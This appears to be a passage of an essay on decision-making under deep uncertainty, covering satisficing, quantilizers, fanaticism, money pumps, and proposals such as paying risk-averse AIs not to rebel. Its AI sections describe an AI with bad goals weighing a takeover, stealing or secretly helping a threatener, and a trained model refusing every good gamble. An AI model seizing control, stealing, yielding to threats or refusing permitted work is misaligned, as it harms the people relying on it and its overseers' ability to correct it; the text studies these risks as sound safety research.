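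If the program simulates one game and wins, its estimate for the second move rises from 1/2 to 5/9. A loss in the next simulation would only bring the estimate back to 1/2, level with the first move. One more simulation therefore can't make the program prefer the first move, so under the single-step assumption it stops. Its expected result, after subtracting the penalty for simulating, is 0.523 wins. The best policy continues until simulated wins and losses differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average and raises the expected result to 0.532.

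Hay and colleagues prove that the single-step rule can stop too soon but never recommends another computation when the optimal policy would stop. Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the assumption is untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

An optimal policy eventually stops deliberating. Hay and colleagues show that its expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. In the example, learning the second move's true rate would raise the chance of winning from 1/2 to 7/12, a gain of 1/12, so the program should run at most 17 simulations on average. The number of simulations has no fixed maximum, because wins and losses might stay nearly level for a long time, but the chance that the program needs more than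 20 is only about 1 in 3,300.

These results depend on conditions that often fail under deep uncertainty. The proof assumes bounded utility. In the St. Petersburg search, perfect information has infinite value and the limit disappears. The agent also needs probabilities for what each computation will reveal. A program can estimate these from thousands of games, but an altruist deciding whether to spend another year studying the far future has no comparable data. Estimating the value of a computation also takes computing time. Russell and Wefald keep that time short with a simple formula, but they do not show that applying the formula is the best use of the time.

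### Good enough across many futures

Lempert and colleagues apply a related idea to public policy in robust decision making, a method that searches for policies that do acceptably in a wide range of scenarios. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that expected value calculations work well for comparing health charities with good evidence, but are often the wrong tool elsewhere.

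Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. The researchers could fix some quantities, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide (280 parts per million), but could only give a range for others, such as the elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs (0 to 0.1). They used 1,611 combinations of values to identify the five quantities that mattered most, then varied those and held the rest at their averages. They then measured each policy's regret in every scenario.

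The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people differed in their preferences and either energy technologies brought increasing returns as their use grew or people learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination did better when severe climate damage and these departures from standard economics were both at least moderately likely. A government can use that finding without agreeing on exact probabilities, because it only has to judge whether both are that likely.

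*Info-gap decision theory*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before an option's result became unacceptable. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose such "robust satisficing" as a standard of rationality where maximising utility may be self-deceptive. Suppose a town expects floods to reach 3 metres. One sea wall is worth £90 million if the estimate is right and £20 million less for each metre of error. Another is worth £70 million, less £5 million for each metre. If the town needs a wall worth at least £50 million, the first tolerates an error of 2 metres and the second an error of 4, so it should build the second. If it needs one worth at least £80 million, the first tolerates an error of half a metre and the second falls short even if the estimate is exact.

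The choice therefore depends on where the town sets its standard. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has raised a more serious objection, that the method searches outwards from an estimate the agent has little reason to trust under deep uncertainty. If floods might reach anywhere up to 20 metres, the town learns little about how a wall will do from knowing that it tolerates an error of 4 metres around a guess of 3. The method would also give the worst score to a third wall that falls just short of the standard near 3 metres but meets it at most other heights. Defenders could reply that large errors are less likely than small ones, but the method was meant to work without such claims about probability.

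Robust decision making has a similar difficulty, because the width of "a wide range of scenarios" depends on how it is measured. In the gamble on 10²⁰ lives, the evidence allows any probability of success from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹². Suppose an option is acceptable if it is worth at least 100 lives in expectation. The gamble is then acceptable whenever the probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or more, which is three-quarters of the range if each power of ten counts equally, but 99.9999% if equal intervals of probability count equally. An option that was acceptable across 90% of the range on both measures would be more robust than the gamble on the first measure and less robust on the second.

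Mogensen and Thorstad consider whether such a measure is really a probability. They suggest it need not be when an agent counts probability functions. If the evidence supports the whole set of functions, no member is the "true" one, so weighting part of the set is not the same as judging how likely that part is to be right. This reply does not work when the agent counts scenarios, as most analyses do, because exactly one scenario will come true.

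They also give a reason to ask which option is acceptable on most functions rather than which is best on most. Suppose 60% of a committee favours combining the tax and the subsidy, and 40% favours the tax alone. If someone splits the combined policy into versions with a large and a small subsidy, its supporters may divide evenly, and the tax wins with 40% of the votes. Under *approval voting*, where members vote for every option they find acceptable, supporters of the combined policy can vote for both versions. But this works only if the standard for acceptability is fixed. Robalino and Lempert used regret, which can change when someone adds another option, as happened with the seafront resort. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard also suits catastrophes better, since a runaway greenhouse effect would be catastrophic even if nothing could have prevented it.

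### Settling for less on principle

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing as a principle, rather than as a way of coping with limited time or knowledge. He argued that an act can be right because its results are good enough, even when the agent knows of a better act that requires no extra sacrifice. In his example, someone sells a house at a price that satisfies them although they could easily get more.

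Thorstad suspects that readers who agree with Slote are imagining some drawback to asking for more, such as a slower sale. If there were no drawback, the seller could take the extra money and give it to charity. A seller who leaves the money with the buyer because the buyer will make better use of it is still maximising value.

The principle also needs a definition of "good enough". In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka distinguishes an absolute standard from a comparative one. Suppose the absolute standard is 1,000 survivors of a disaster, and the comparative standard is 80% of the greatest improvement the agent could make. If nobody is safe yet and the agent can save at most 500 people, the absolute standard requires saving all 500, and the comparative standard requires saving 400. If 1,000 people are already safe and the agent can save up to 500 more, the absolute standard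 requires nothing further, but the comparative standard still requires saving 400.

Bradley (2006) argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that every version of the principle permits an agent to prevent a better outcome by bringing about a worse one. If 1,500 people are about to escape the disaster, an agent with the absolute standard may stop 500 of them, because 1,000 survivors are enough. Some satisficers allow an agent to do less than its best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice, but Bradley argues that this does not solve the problem. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) offers a version designed to meet the objection. Any successful version has to explain, by something other than the number of survivors, why failing to save 500 people can be acceptable when stopping their escape is not.

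Satisficing is easier to defend when the agent does not know all its options. The philosopher Tucker reports a consensus that an agent may then take the best option it knows of, as long as that option is good enough.

Settling for what is good enough is even easier to defend when there is no best option. The owner of the ever-improving wine and the man offered days in Heaven must both either stop at a point worse than some later one or never stop at all. Bradley's objection has little force here, because for every choice that does any good, the agent could have made a better one. The agent's standard will be somewhat arbitrary, but someone who opens the wine after nine years does better than someone who never opens it.

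### Whether a standard prevents fanaticism

A standard of "good enough" that ends a search may not rule out a long shot. In the earlier choice between A, which saves 100 lives for sure, and B, which has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ lives and otherwise saves nobody, whether the standard rules out B depends on what it applies to and how high it is.

| What the agent requires | Standard of 100 lives | Standard of 101 lives |
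|---|---|---|
| Every possible outcome meets the standard | A | Neither |
| The best available chance of meeting the standard | A | B |
| Expected value meets the standard | A or B | B |

The top row is a rule from Simon's 1955 paper. It rejects B at any standard above zero because B will probably save nobody. Simon also gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They disliked that option and tried to invent others that depended less on chance. But under deep uncertainty, hardly any option rules out every bad outcome. If catastrophe is possible whatever the agent does, the agent must either reject every option or lower its standard until catastrophe counts as satisfactory, in which case every option passes.

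The rule in the middle row maximises expected utility with a function that is 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for all others. Because this function is bounded, an agent that can already reach its standard for certain will refuse any gamble that might leave it short, however large the prize. An agent that cannot reach its standard safely will risk any loss for a chance of reaching it. For example, if its standard is 101 survivors, it will give up a certain rescue of 100 people for a tiny chance of saving 101.

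A standard for expected value gives the least protection. B is worth 100 million lives in expectation, so it passes easily. If the standard is 100 lives, the agent may choose either option and takes whichever it examines first. This still helps somewhat in practice, since an agent that finds A first stops looking before it considers B. If the standard is higher, the agent must take B.

An agent could instead set separate standards for the size of a prize and the chance of getting it. Suppose the person on their deathbed wants at least a billion more years of life, with a probability of at least 99%. They would accept the devil's first ten trades, which together give them a 99.0% chance of ten billion years, and refuse the eleventh, which would lower the chance to 98.9%. If their standards also adjust to experience, as Simon suggests, they are less likely to keep refusing. The devil's offers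 come easily, so the person would start to demand more years, and after enough disappointments they might accept a lower probability too.

Someone who stops at the tenth ticket can agree with the fanatic that every trade is an improvement and say only that they have enough. But then, like Slote's seller, they are turning down something that they admit is better and could have for nothing.

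## Building AI agents that are neither reckless nor inert

A person who has had enough of the devil's trades can stop. The designer of an AI agent has to decide in advance what counts as enough, and the agent will then apply that standard in situations the designer never imagined. Each of the main proposals has a setting the designer must choose, which at one extreme makes the agent gamble for enormous prizes and at the other makes it do nothing useful.

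### Satisficers

A satisficing AI, based on Simon's idea, accepts the first plan it finds whose expected utility reaches a fixed level. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and the level is 9. It could accept a plan with a 90% chance of making ten paperclips from a few feet of wire. But it could also accept a plan to seize the world's steel mills and make a trillion paperclips, because the level is only a minimum.

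Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a further problem in a 2011 blog post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program could turn itself into a paperclip maximiser. A maximiser expects to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. So if the satisficer has any plan that is good enough, becoming a maximiser is good enough too. That plan may also be easier to find, since the new program can work out the details.

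Armstrong's argument shows that the satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, but it doesn't show that the satisficer has a reason to become one. A designer could make the agent consider modest plans first, but the agent's safety would then come mostly from the order of its search rather than from its satisficing standard.

A bounded utility function that stops rising at ten paperclips removes the reason to make a trillion. However, an agent that maximises this function will try to maximise the probability that it has ten. It can never be certain, so it may go on counting and guarding them for ever. The limit can also be set badly, either at zero, where doing nothing meets it, or so high that only extreme plans do.

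### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a different kind of limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as that of a person doing the same job. It then takes these steps:

1. Rank the possible actions by expected utility.
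2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their combined probability under the base distribution is *q*.
3. Choose at random among the actions kept, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With *q* = 0.01, a program could approximate this by generating 10,000 actions that a person might plausibly take, ranking them, and picking one of the best 100 at random.

Quantilization limits how much more harm an agent can do than the person it imitates. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the base distribution multiplies the probability of each action kept by 1/*q* and reduces the rest to zero. So the agent's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If a person would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻⁶, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one with a probability of at most 10⁻⁴. The probability is that high only if every catastrophic action is among the top 1%.

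The limit applies to any cost that is never negative, even one the designer has not thought of. This helps under deep uncertainty because the designer does not have to list the possible disasters. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing achieves higher expected utility while meeting the same limit for every such cost.

At *q* = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, so it is no better at the job than a person. As *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser, but the guarantee disappears before then, because at *q* = 10⁻⁶ the example's upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe is already 1.

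A quantilizer can resist Pascal's mugger even if its utility is unbounded. Instead of always taking the highest-ranked action, it might sample from the top 1% of what people would do in its position. Paying the mugger might rank above every other action, but if only one person in a million would pay, the agent pays with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. This protection depends on people rarely paying, so the agent would be no safer than people in situations where they often act foolishly.

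The same arithmetic makes it hard for the agent to do anything unusually good. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of designing a new drug, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-10-million chance. Lowering *q* raises this chance and the permitted chance of catastrophe by the same factor.

Repeated choices weaken the protection. If each choice carries an independent 10⁻⁴ chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 choices is about 63%. The upper limit on risk can grow faster when a harmful plan takes several steps. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of three steps can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 100 each time, raising it from 10⁻⁶ to 1. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this multiplication, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

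### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

The base distribution needs a source, and people's behaviour may be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can ask a mentor, possibly a human, to act in its place.

The agent has many models of how the world works and gives each a probability based on what it has observed. It collects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, then judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of them. This rule is much like the cautious one that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived, except that the designer can make the agent more pessimistic by raising the level, which adds less probable models.

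Suppose there are three models, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a plan has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under them. The mentor would earn 0.6 under any of them. If the level is 80%, the agent considers the first two models, values its plan at 0.8 and acts. If the level is 95%, it also considers the third, values the plan at 0.1 and leaves the decision to the mentor. (The full rule for when to defer is more complicated.)

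Cohen and Hutter prove two results, given assumptions about the agent's set of models. First, a designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that the probability of it ever causing a kind of event that has not happened before is as close to zero as the designer likes, even if the designer can't specify these events precisely. Second, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero.

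Without a mentor, such an agent could easily be inert. If one of its models predicts that every unfamiliar action will be disastrous, the agent never tries one and so never learns that the model was wrong. The mentor solves this problem by trying things while the agent watches. But the second result describes the long run and doesn't establish when the agent will start acting for itself. An agent that considers many improbable models might defer to the mentor for longer than its designers are willing to wait.

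The first result also doesn't guarantee safety in the usual sense, because once a mentor has caused an accident, the guarantee no longer rules out accidents of that kind. An agent that avoids all unprecedented events will avoid good ones too, such as the first use of a new cure. The proofs concern an ideal agent with far more computing power than any real machine, so they show that the combination is possible but not how to build it.

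### Paying an AI not to gamble

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. They hope that an AI that turned out to have bad goals would then prefer a modest, reliable salary to a risky attempt to seize control of the world.

Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, values each one equally, and thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe. To make cooperation more attractive, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. The proposal is to give the AI this utility function instead:

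u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α determines how risk-averse the AI is. The function has the same form as the bounded function that protected Pascal from the mugger.

Let α be 0.01, and suppose that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing. Since utility never exceeds 1, a 50% chance of even the whole universe is worth at most 0.5. The AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars, so it cooperates if

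0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when *x* is at least about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. The necessary offer depends heavily on how far the AI trusts the humans:

| Chance the AI gives to being paid | Offer needed to outweigh a 50% chance of the universe |
|---|---|
| 90% | $81 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $394 |
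| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | No offer is enough |

The AI is timid in the sense that Beckstead and Thomas criticise, because it gives up an arbitrarily large gain for one extra percentage point of safety. Forethought concedes that this seems unwise, but the aim is to make an AI with bad goals easy to bargain with, and that doesn't require its preferences to be wise.

An exponential utility function has the further advantage of giving the AI constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so the AI doesn't become bolder as its wages accumulate. Trainers can also tell whether it has chosen correctly without knowing how rich it thinks it is.

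A cautious AI can still be useful, because it is cautious only with its own resources. Investment firms pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take sensible risks with the firm's money, and developers could do the same with AIs. Payment might also get more work out of a reluctant AI. Suppose a safety task would lower an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want nearly 2% of the universe to do the task, while the cautious AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99.

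No payment will restrain an AI that is almost certain to win. Forethought expects payments to work mainly on earlier, weaker systems, which could then help make later ones safe.

### Too much caution leads to theft

Making an AI as risk-averse as possible may not be the safest choice. An AI that cares mainly about certainty will take a small sum it is almost sure to get over a larger one it might not. For example, it would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

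| α | Utility of cooperating | Utility of stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 | Cooperate |
| 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.63 | Steal |

The AI begins to prefer theft when α is about 0.07. At that level of risk aversion, $394 is already worth almost as much as any larger sum, so raising the wage doesn't help much and the chance of payment has to rise instead.

There is more room in the other direction. With α at 0.000001, the AI is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, much like a risk-neutral agent. It would still give up a 50% chance of the universe for a 51% chance of about $3.94 million. That is roughly $1,000 a day, perhaps a reasonable wage for a very capable worker.

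### Large losses and threats

The function has an upper limit but no lower one. If *w* can be negative, the AI is fanatical about harms, as Russell showed for agents with this kind of utility function. Forethought gives the example of an AI whose utility rises with the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, with α set to 0.01. A one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips lowers its expected utility by about 4.9. Blue paperclips can never add more than 1, so the AI gives up a near-certainty of any number of them to avoid that risk.

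Such an AI might seize power to make disasters impossible. Forethought replies that the AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips. Rebelling has a 50% chance of removing this danger, so it leaves a 10% chance of disaster. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but this includes a 10.2% chance of a disaster in which the AI has been paid and can use its $394 to offset some of the damage. Because the curve is so steep, this reduces the disutility by about 98%. The remaining 9.8% chance of an unsoftened disaster is slightly lower than the 10% from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

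This works only if money is still useful after a disaster. If the AI cannot spend its wages after a nuclear war, for example, having them doesn't make the war any less bad for the AI, so rebellion looks better to it.

The same concern could make the AI disobey. Suppose the AI is paid for following an instruction that would increase the risk of disaster. If it has a 50% chance of being paid and able to spend the money when disaster strikes, it will tolerate a doubling of the risk, and with a 90% chance it will tolerate a tenfold increase. But when the original risk is tiny, a harmless instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure of getting and being able to spend its pay. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of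 risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefers an AI that follows instructions within set limits.

Someone could exploit the same weakness with a threat, as in the original version of Pascal's mugging. Suppose they say they will make 3,000 red paperclips unless the AI secretly helps them. If helping lowers the chance of this by one in a trillion, helping is worth about 10.7 units of utility to the AI, more than any number of blue paperclips. Adding 230 red paperclips to the threat makes helping worth about ten times as much.

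According to the proposal, developers can give the AI more reason to obey them than an outsider can. They watch the AI closely, control its pay and have a record of keeping promises, whereas an outsider's threat may be a bluff or a test. They could also pay the AI extra for reporting threats, so that it could offset the damage if one were carried out. This seems right for threats that leave the AI able to act afterwards. Extra pay is useless against a threat to make the red paperclips and then destroy the Earth, and the developers might need threats of their own. The proposal leaves open whether developers would find that ethically acceptable.

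The problem is less serious for an AI that wants resources for their own sake, since the worst anyone can do to it is leave it with nothing. But developers may not know whether theirs is this kind of AI.

Cluelessness could make takeover more appealing to a risk-averse AI. If the AI spends its wages on paperclips, the indirect effects could unpredictably change the long-run number of paperclips. A risk-averse AI dislikes that variation, and a successful takeover would remove much of it. Forethought calculates that this barely changes the necessary payment. When a successful rebellion would yield 1,000 paperclips, independent variation of any size in the other outcomes raises the payment from 392.95 paperclips' worth to 393.18.

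### Training on small gambles

Developers can't safely offer an AI real chances to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its attitude to risk stays the same when the stakes are enormous. One suggestion is to give an AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, reward it for choosing as the target function requires, and let it spend its winnings.

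Another option is to pay the AI during ordinary training so that its utility rises in proportion to its training score. Suppose each success should add 0.1 to utility and α is 0.01. The first success then earns about $10.50 and the ninth about $69, because a richer AI needs more money for the same gain in utility. The policy with the highest expected score then also has the highest expected utility.

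Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether what a model learns from small gambles carries over to vast ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100, then had it choose between a safe option called "Cooperate" and small chances of astronomical prizes. Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time.

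| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options are exactly tied | About 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

The learned caution held at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. But even the best models took the long shot about 30% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues conclude is too often for a reliable failsafe. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to score reasoning instead of making choices. It ranked properly risk-averse reasoning above both risk-neutral and excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Recognising the right degree of caution is easier than showing it, so this result is encouraging mainly because such a model could be used to train others.

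In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried describing the desired character instead of demonstrating the right choices. They wrote 12 versions of a short "constitution" containing statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the target function with α = 0.01. One copy of a model, the teacher, had the constitution in its instructions. A second copy, the student, learned without the constitution to respond as the teacher would to 960 everyday dilemmas about money, careers, research and other subjects. The test used a different format, which listed options with numerical probabilities.

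The researchers also tested for over-caution. In one test, they offered the model gambles that an agent with α = 0.01 should accept and one with α = 0.10 should refuse. In another, they asked it how much of a budget to put into a gamble and checked whether its answer was closest to the right amount for α = 0.01, for α = 0.10 or for a risk-neutral agent. The table gives the results for the best student of each model, chosen by its score on the large-stakes tests.

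| Model | Safe choices at large stakes, before training | After training | Good gambles accepted after training | Budgets closest to the target after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 97% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 59% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma-4-31B refused every good gamble and put nothing into any of the budgets, although it seems the most successful model on the test for recklessness. The constitution did not cause this, because the model's teacher had the same text in its instructions and accepted every one of those gambles. The constitution also included an instruction to write out the calculation before choosing, but on the budget questions Gemma-4-31B typically replied with only a number. It therefore appears to have learned to refuse risk instead of weighing it.

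Dhoot and colleagues used a third test, from the earlier study, in which the wrong option stands for a small theft. All 12 Gemma-4-31B students did worse on it than the untrained model, which may be another sign of over-caution. This evidence is weaker because a risk-neutral agent would also choose the "theft" in at least one of the questions.

Training on worked answers, with some tied questions, did better on this model, which then chose the safe option 89% of the time at large stakes and still accepted every good gamble. But after the same training, Qwen3.8-27B chose the safe option only 16% of the time, slightly less than before. No method worked well on all four models. The comparison also favours the constitutions, because the researchers picked the best of 12 students for them but ran each of the other methods once.

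The caution did not always extend to other goods. The best Gemma-4-31B student became much more careful with computing time, choosing the target option 81% of the time, up from 23%, but its choices about saving lives scored about 15% both before and after training. As a side effect, training made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Their scores on a standard test of general knowledge hardly changed.

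### What developers' published rules ask for

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Forethought summarizes the current guidance as roughly obedience within limits, and suggests adding risk aversion about resources.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains a short list of things the model must never do, such as helping to build a biological weapon. These rules limit the model's own actions and do not require it to do whatever would best prevent such a weapon. Unlike the ambulance driver, the model can always obey all of these rules at once by refusing. It should also keep to them when it cannot immediately answer an argument for breaking one, which is a sensible way to respond to Pascal's mugger.

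An agent could satisfy all of those limits by doing nothing. The constitution therefore says that needless refusal has real downsides and that being unhelpful is not automatically safe. On long tasks, the model should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer and make its choices easy to reverse. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (December 2025) similarly advises the model to assume good intentions where it reasonably can, to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the disruption of asking the user a question.

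Neither document sets a figure like *q* or α, so the balance depends on the model's judgement. This is more flexible than a formula, but it makes mistakes harder to detect. Anyone can calculate whether an agent with α = 0.01 should take $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but two careful readers might disagree about whether a particular refusal was needless.

Training a model to behave well can also unintentionally make it cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. The effect persisted under varied instructions and also influenced the models' economic forecasts. A developer who adds deliberate risk aversion should therefore measure how cautious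 the model already is, or the model may refuse good gambles, as Gemma-4-31B did.

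## Can the holder of each view be led into a sure loss?

An agent that refuses every good gamble, as one of the trained models did, misses out on gains. Some agents do worse, because a clever trader can use a series of offers to get them to pay for something they already own. Decision theorists call such a series a *money pump* and use it to test whether preferences are rational.

### What a money pump is meant to prove

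Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955. A university dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, they prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate has the original contract and $60 less.

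Losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know all the offers in advance. A candidate who knows them can escape this scheme. They foresee that if they accepted the second change, to an associate professorship, they would then pay to change that into a full professorship and end up where they started. So they stop at the assistant professorship, having paid $20 for a position they preferred to their original one.

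But the dean can exploit this candidate too, by first asking for $20 to make no offers at all. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate professorship, and if they refuse that, the assistant professorship. The candidate knows that they would accept the assistant professorship if it were offered, and that they would therefore accept the associate professorship. If they don't pay, then, they will end up as an associate professor. Being a full professor instead is worth more than $20 to them, so they pay to keep a contract they already have.

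Reasoning from the last choice to the first is called *backward induction*. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that it usually assumes, implausibly, that the agent would go on choosing rationally, and trusting itself to do so, even after an irrational move. The dean's second scheme avoids this problem because the choice reached by backward induction at each stage ends the dealings.

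Tarsney uses three principles to turn a pump into an argument against an agent's preferences:

- *Preferential choice*: when no further choices follow, the agent never takes an option if it prefers another.
- *Sophisticated choice*: at earlier points, the agent treats its own predictable later choices as fixed and takes the best prospect they allow.
- *Non-domination*: an agent with rational preferences, who knows what it faces and trusts itself to choose rationally, never takes an action if every plan that includes it is stochastically dominated by a plan that doesn't.

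If following the first two principles makes an agent violate the third, something must be wrong with its preferences.

### A swap the fanatic cannot refuse

An agent that maximises expected value prefers the St. Petersburg game to every prize it can yield. But a fanatic whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved values the game at about six lives, so it would rather have the prize of eight lives. Even so, Tarsney shows that, for any fanatic, someone could design a game with larger prizes that the fanatic would prefer to every one of those prizes.

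Fanaticism implies that for any prize there is a second so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a 1/8 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A *generalised St. Petersburg gamble* pays the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on. It stochastically dominates a 1/8 chance of the third prize and nothing otherwise, which is better than the second for certain. The same reasoning applies to every prize, so the fanatic prefers the gamble to anything it can pay. For the square-root agent, prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on are large enough.

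Tarsney's pump uses a blue coin and a green coin. If the agent maximises the expected number of lives saved, ordinary St. Petersburg prizes will do:

| Flips until heads | Probability | Small game (green coin) | Medium game (blue coin) | Large game (blue coin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The agent first chooses between the Medium game and the Large game. Both depend on the same flips, so the Large game always saves twice as many people. But if the agent chooses the Large game, it will see how many lives it has won and can then swap them for one play of the Small game. It will swap whether it has won eight lives or several billion, because the Small game has infinite expected value.

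An agent that does not look ahead chooses the Large game, swaps its prize and ends up with the Small game. An agent that looks ahead knows it would swap, so it chooses the Medium game. However the coin lands, this second agent saves only half as many people as it would have by choosing the Large game and keeping the prize.

A parallel case with ever larger losses can lead agents that are fanatical only about harms into a sure loss. One such agent is an AI with constant absolute risk aversion whose wealth can fall without limit.

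The pump requires a game with no largest prize. If the prizes were capped, the Small game would have a finite expected value, and the agent would keep any prize above it. Fanatics can therefore say that the problem comes from infinity, not from their attitude to small probabilities. Tarsney thinks their best defence is to reject the ban on dominated choices in infinite cases. If sound principles require an agent to have fanatical preferences, the agent may be unlucky that it can't coordinate its choices, much as Arntzenius and colleagues said of the man in Purgatory.

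Gustafsson is less willing to excuse losses in infinite cases. He considers a trader who offers ever larger sums of money, but who will take everything back and charge a fee if the agent accepts every offer. He argues that rationality cannot require an agent who prefers more money to less to accept every offer, because an agent that knew it would accept every later offer would foresee the fee and refuse the first. He only sketches what the agent should do instead. The two-coin case is harder to excuse than an endless series of offers because it ends after two choices, so a fanatic has to blame the loss on the endless list of possible prizes.

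The other way to avoid the sure loss is *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan even when one would later prefer to depart from it. A resolute fanatic plans to choose the Large game and keep the prize, but when the time comes still prefers the Small game to the prize. Tarsney can see why people should keep to a plan when weakness of will tempts them to abandon it, but not why a past decision should override a preference that is just as rational as the one behind the plan.

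Gustafsson asks what could give the plan this authority. If adopting it changes the agent's preferences, anyone who defends the agent this way concedes that its original preferences were faulty. If adopting it makes departing from the plan impossible, as the ropes did for Odysseus, the agent has used an option that was not in the original problem, and a trader could make that option too expensive. The agent might instead value not having lost out as an end in itself. But by the time of the swap it can no longer change its first choice, so this amounts to worrying about a sunk cost.

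### Paying to avoid a later choice

Kosonen's pump against agents that ignore small probabilities relies on their violation of independence, and needs only ordinary sums of money and a few possible outcomes. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to the amount and ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, Buffon's threshold. It would rather have a 50% chance of £10 million than £1 million for certain. By independence, it should also prefer a 1 in 8,000 chance of that gamble to a 1 in 8,000 chance of £1 million. But a 1 in 8,000 chance of the gamble is only a 1 in 16,000 chance of £10 million, which the agent ignores, so it prefers the chance of £1 million.

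Suppose the agent has a lottery ticket with a 1 in 8,000 chance of winning £1 million. A trader announces that if the ticket wins, he will offer to exchange the £1 million for a coin toss that pays £10 million or nothing. For £10 now, he will promise not to make the offer. The agent knows it would accept the coin toss, which would turn its ticket into a 1 in 16,000 chance of £10 million, and it treats a chance that small as worthless. So it pays the £10. It could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing to pay and then refusing the coin toss.

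Tail discounting does not prevent this. After the agent cuts off the best 1 in 10,000 of its prospects, the ticket still has a 1 in 40,000 chance of winning £1 million, worth about £25, while the chance of £10 million disappears.

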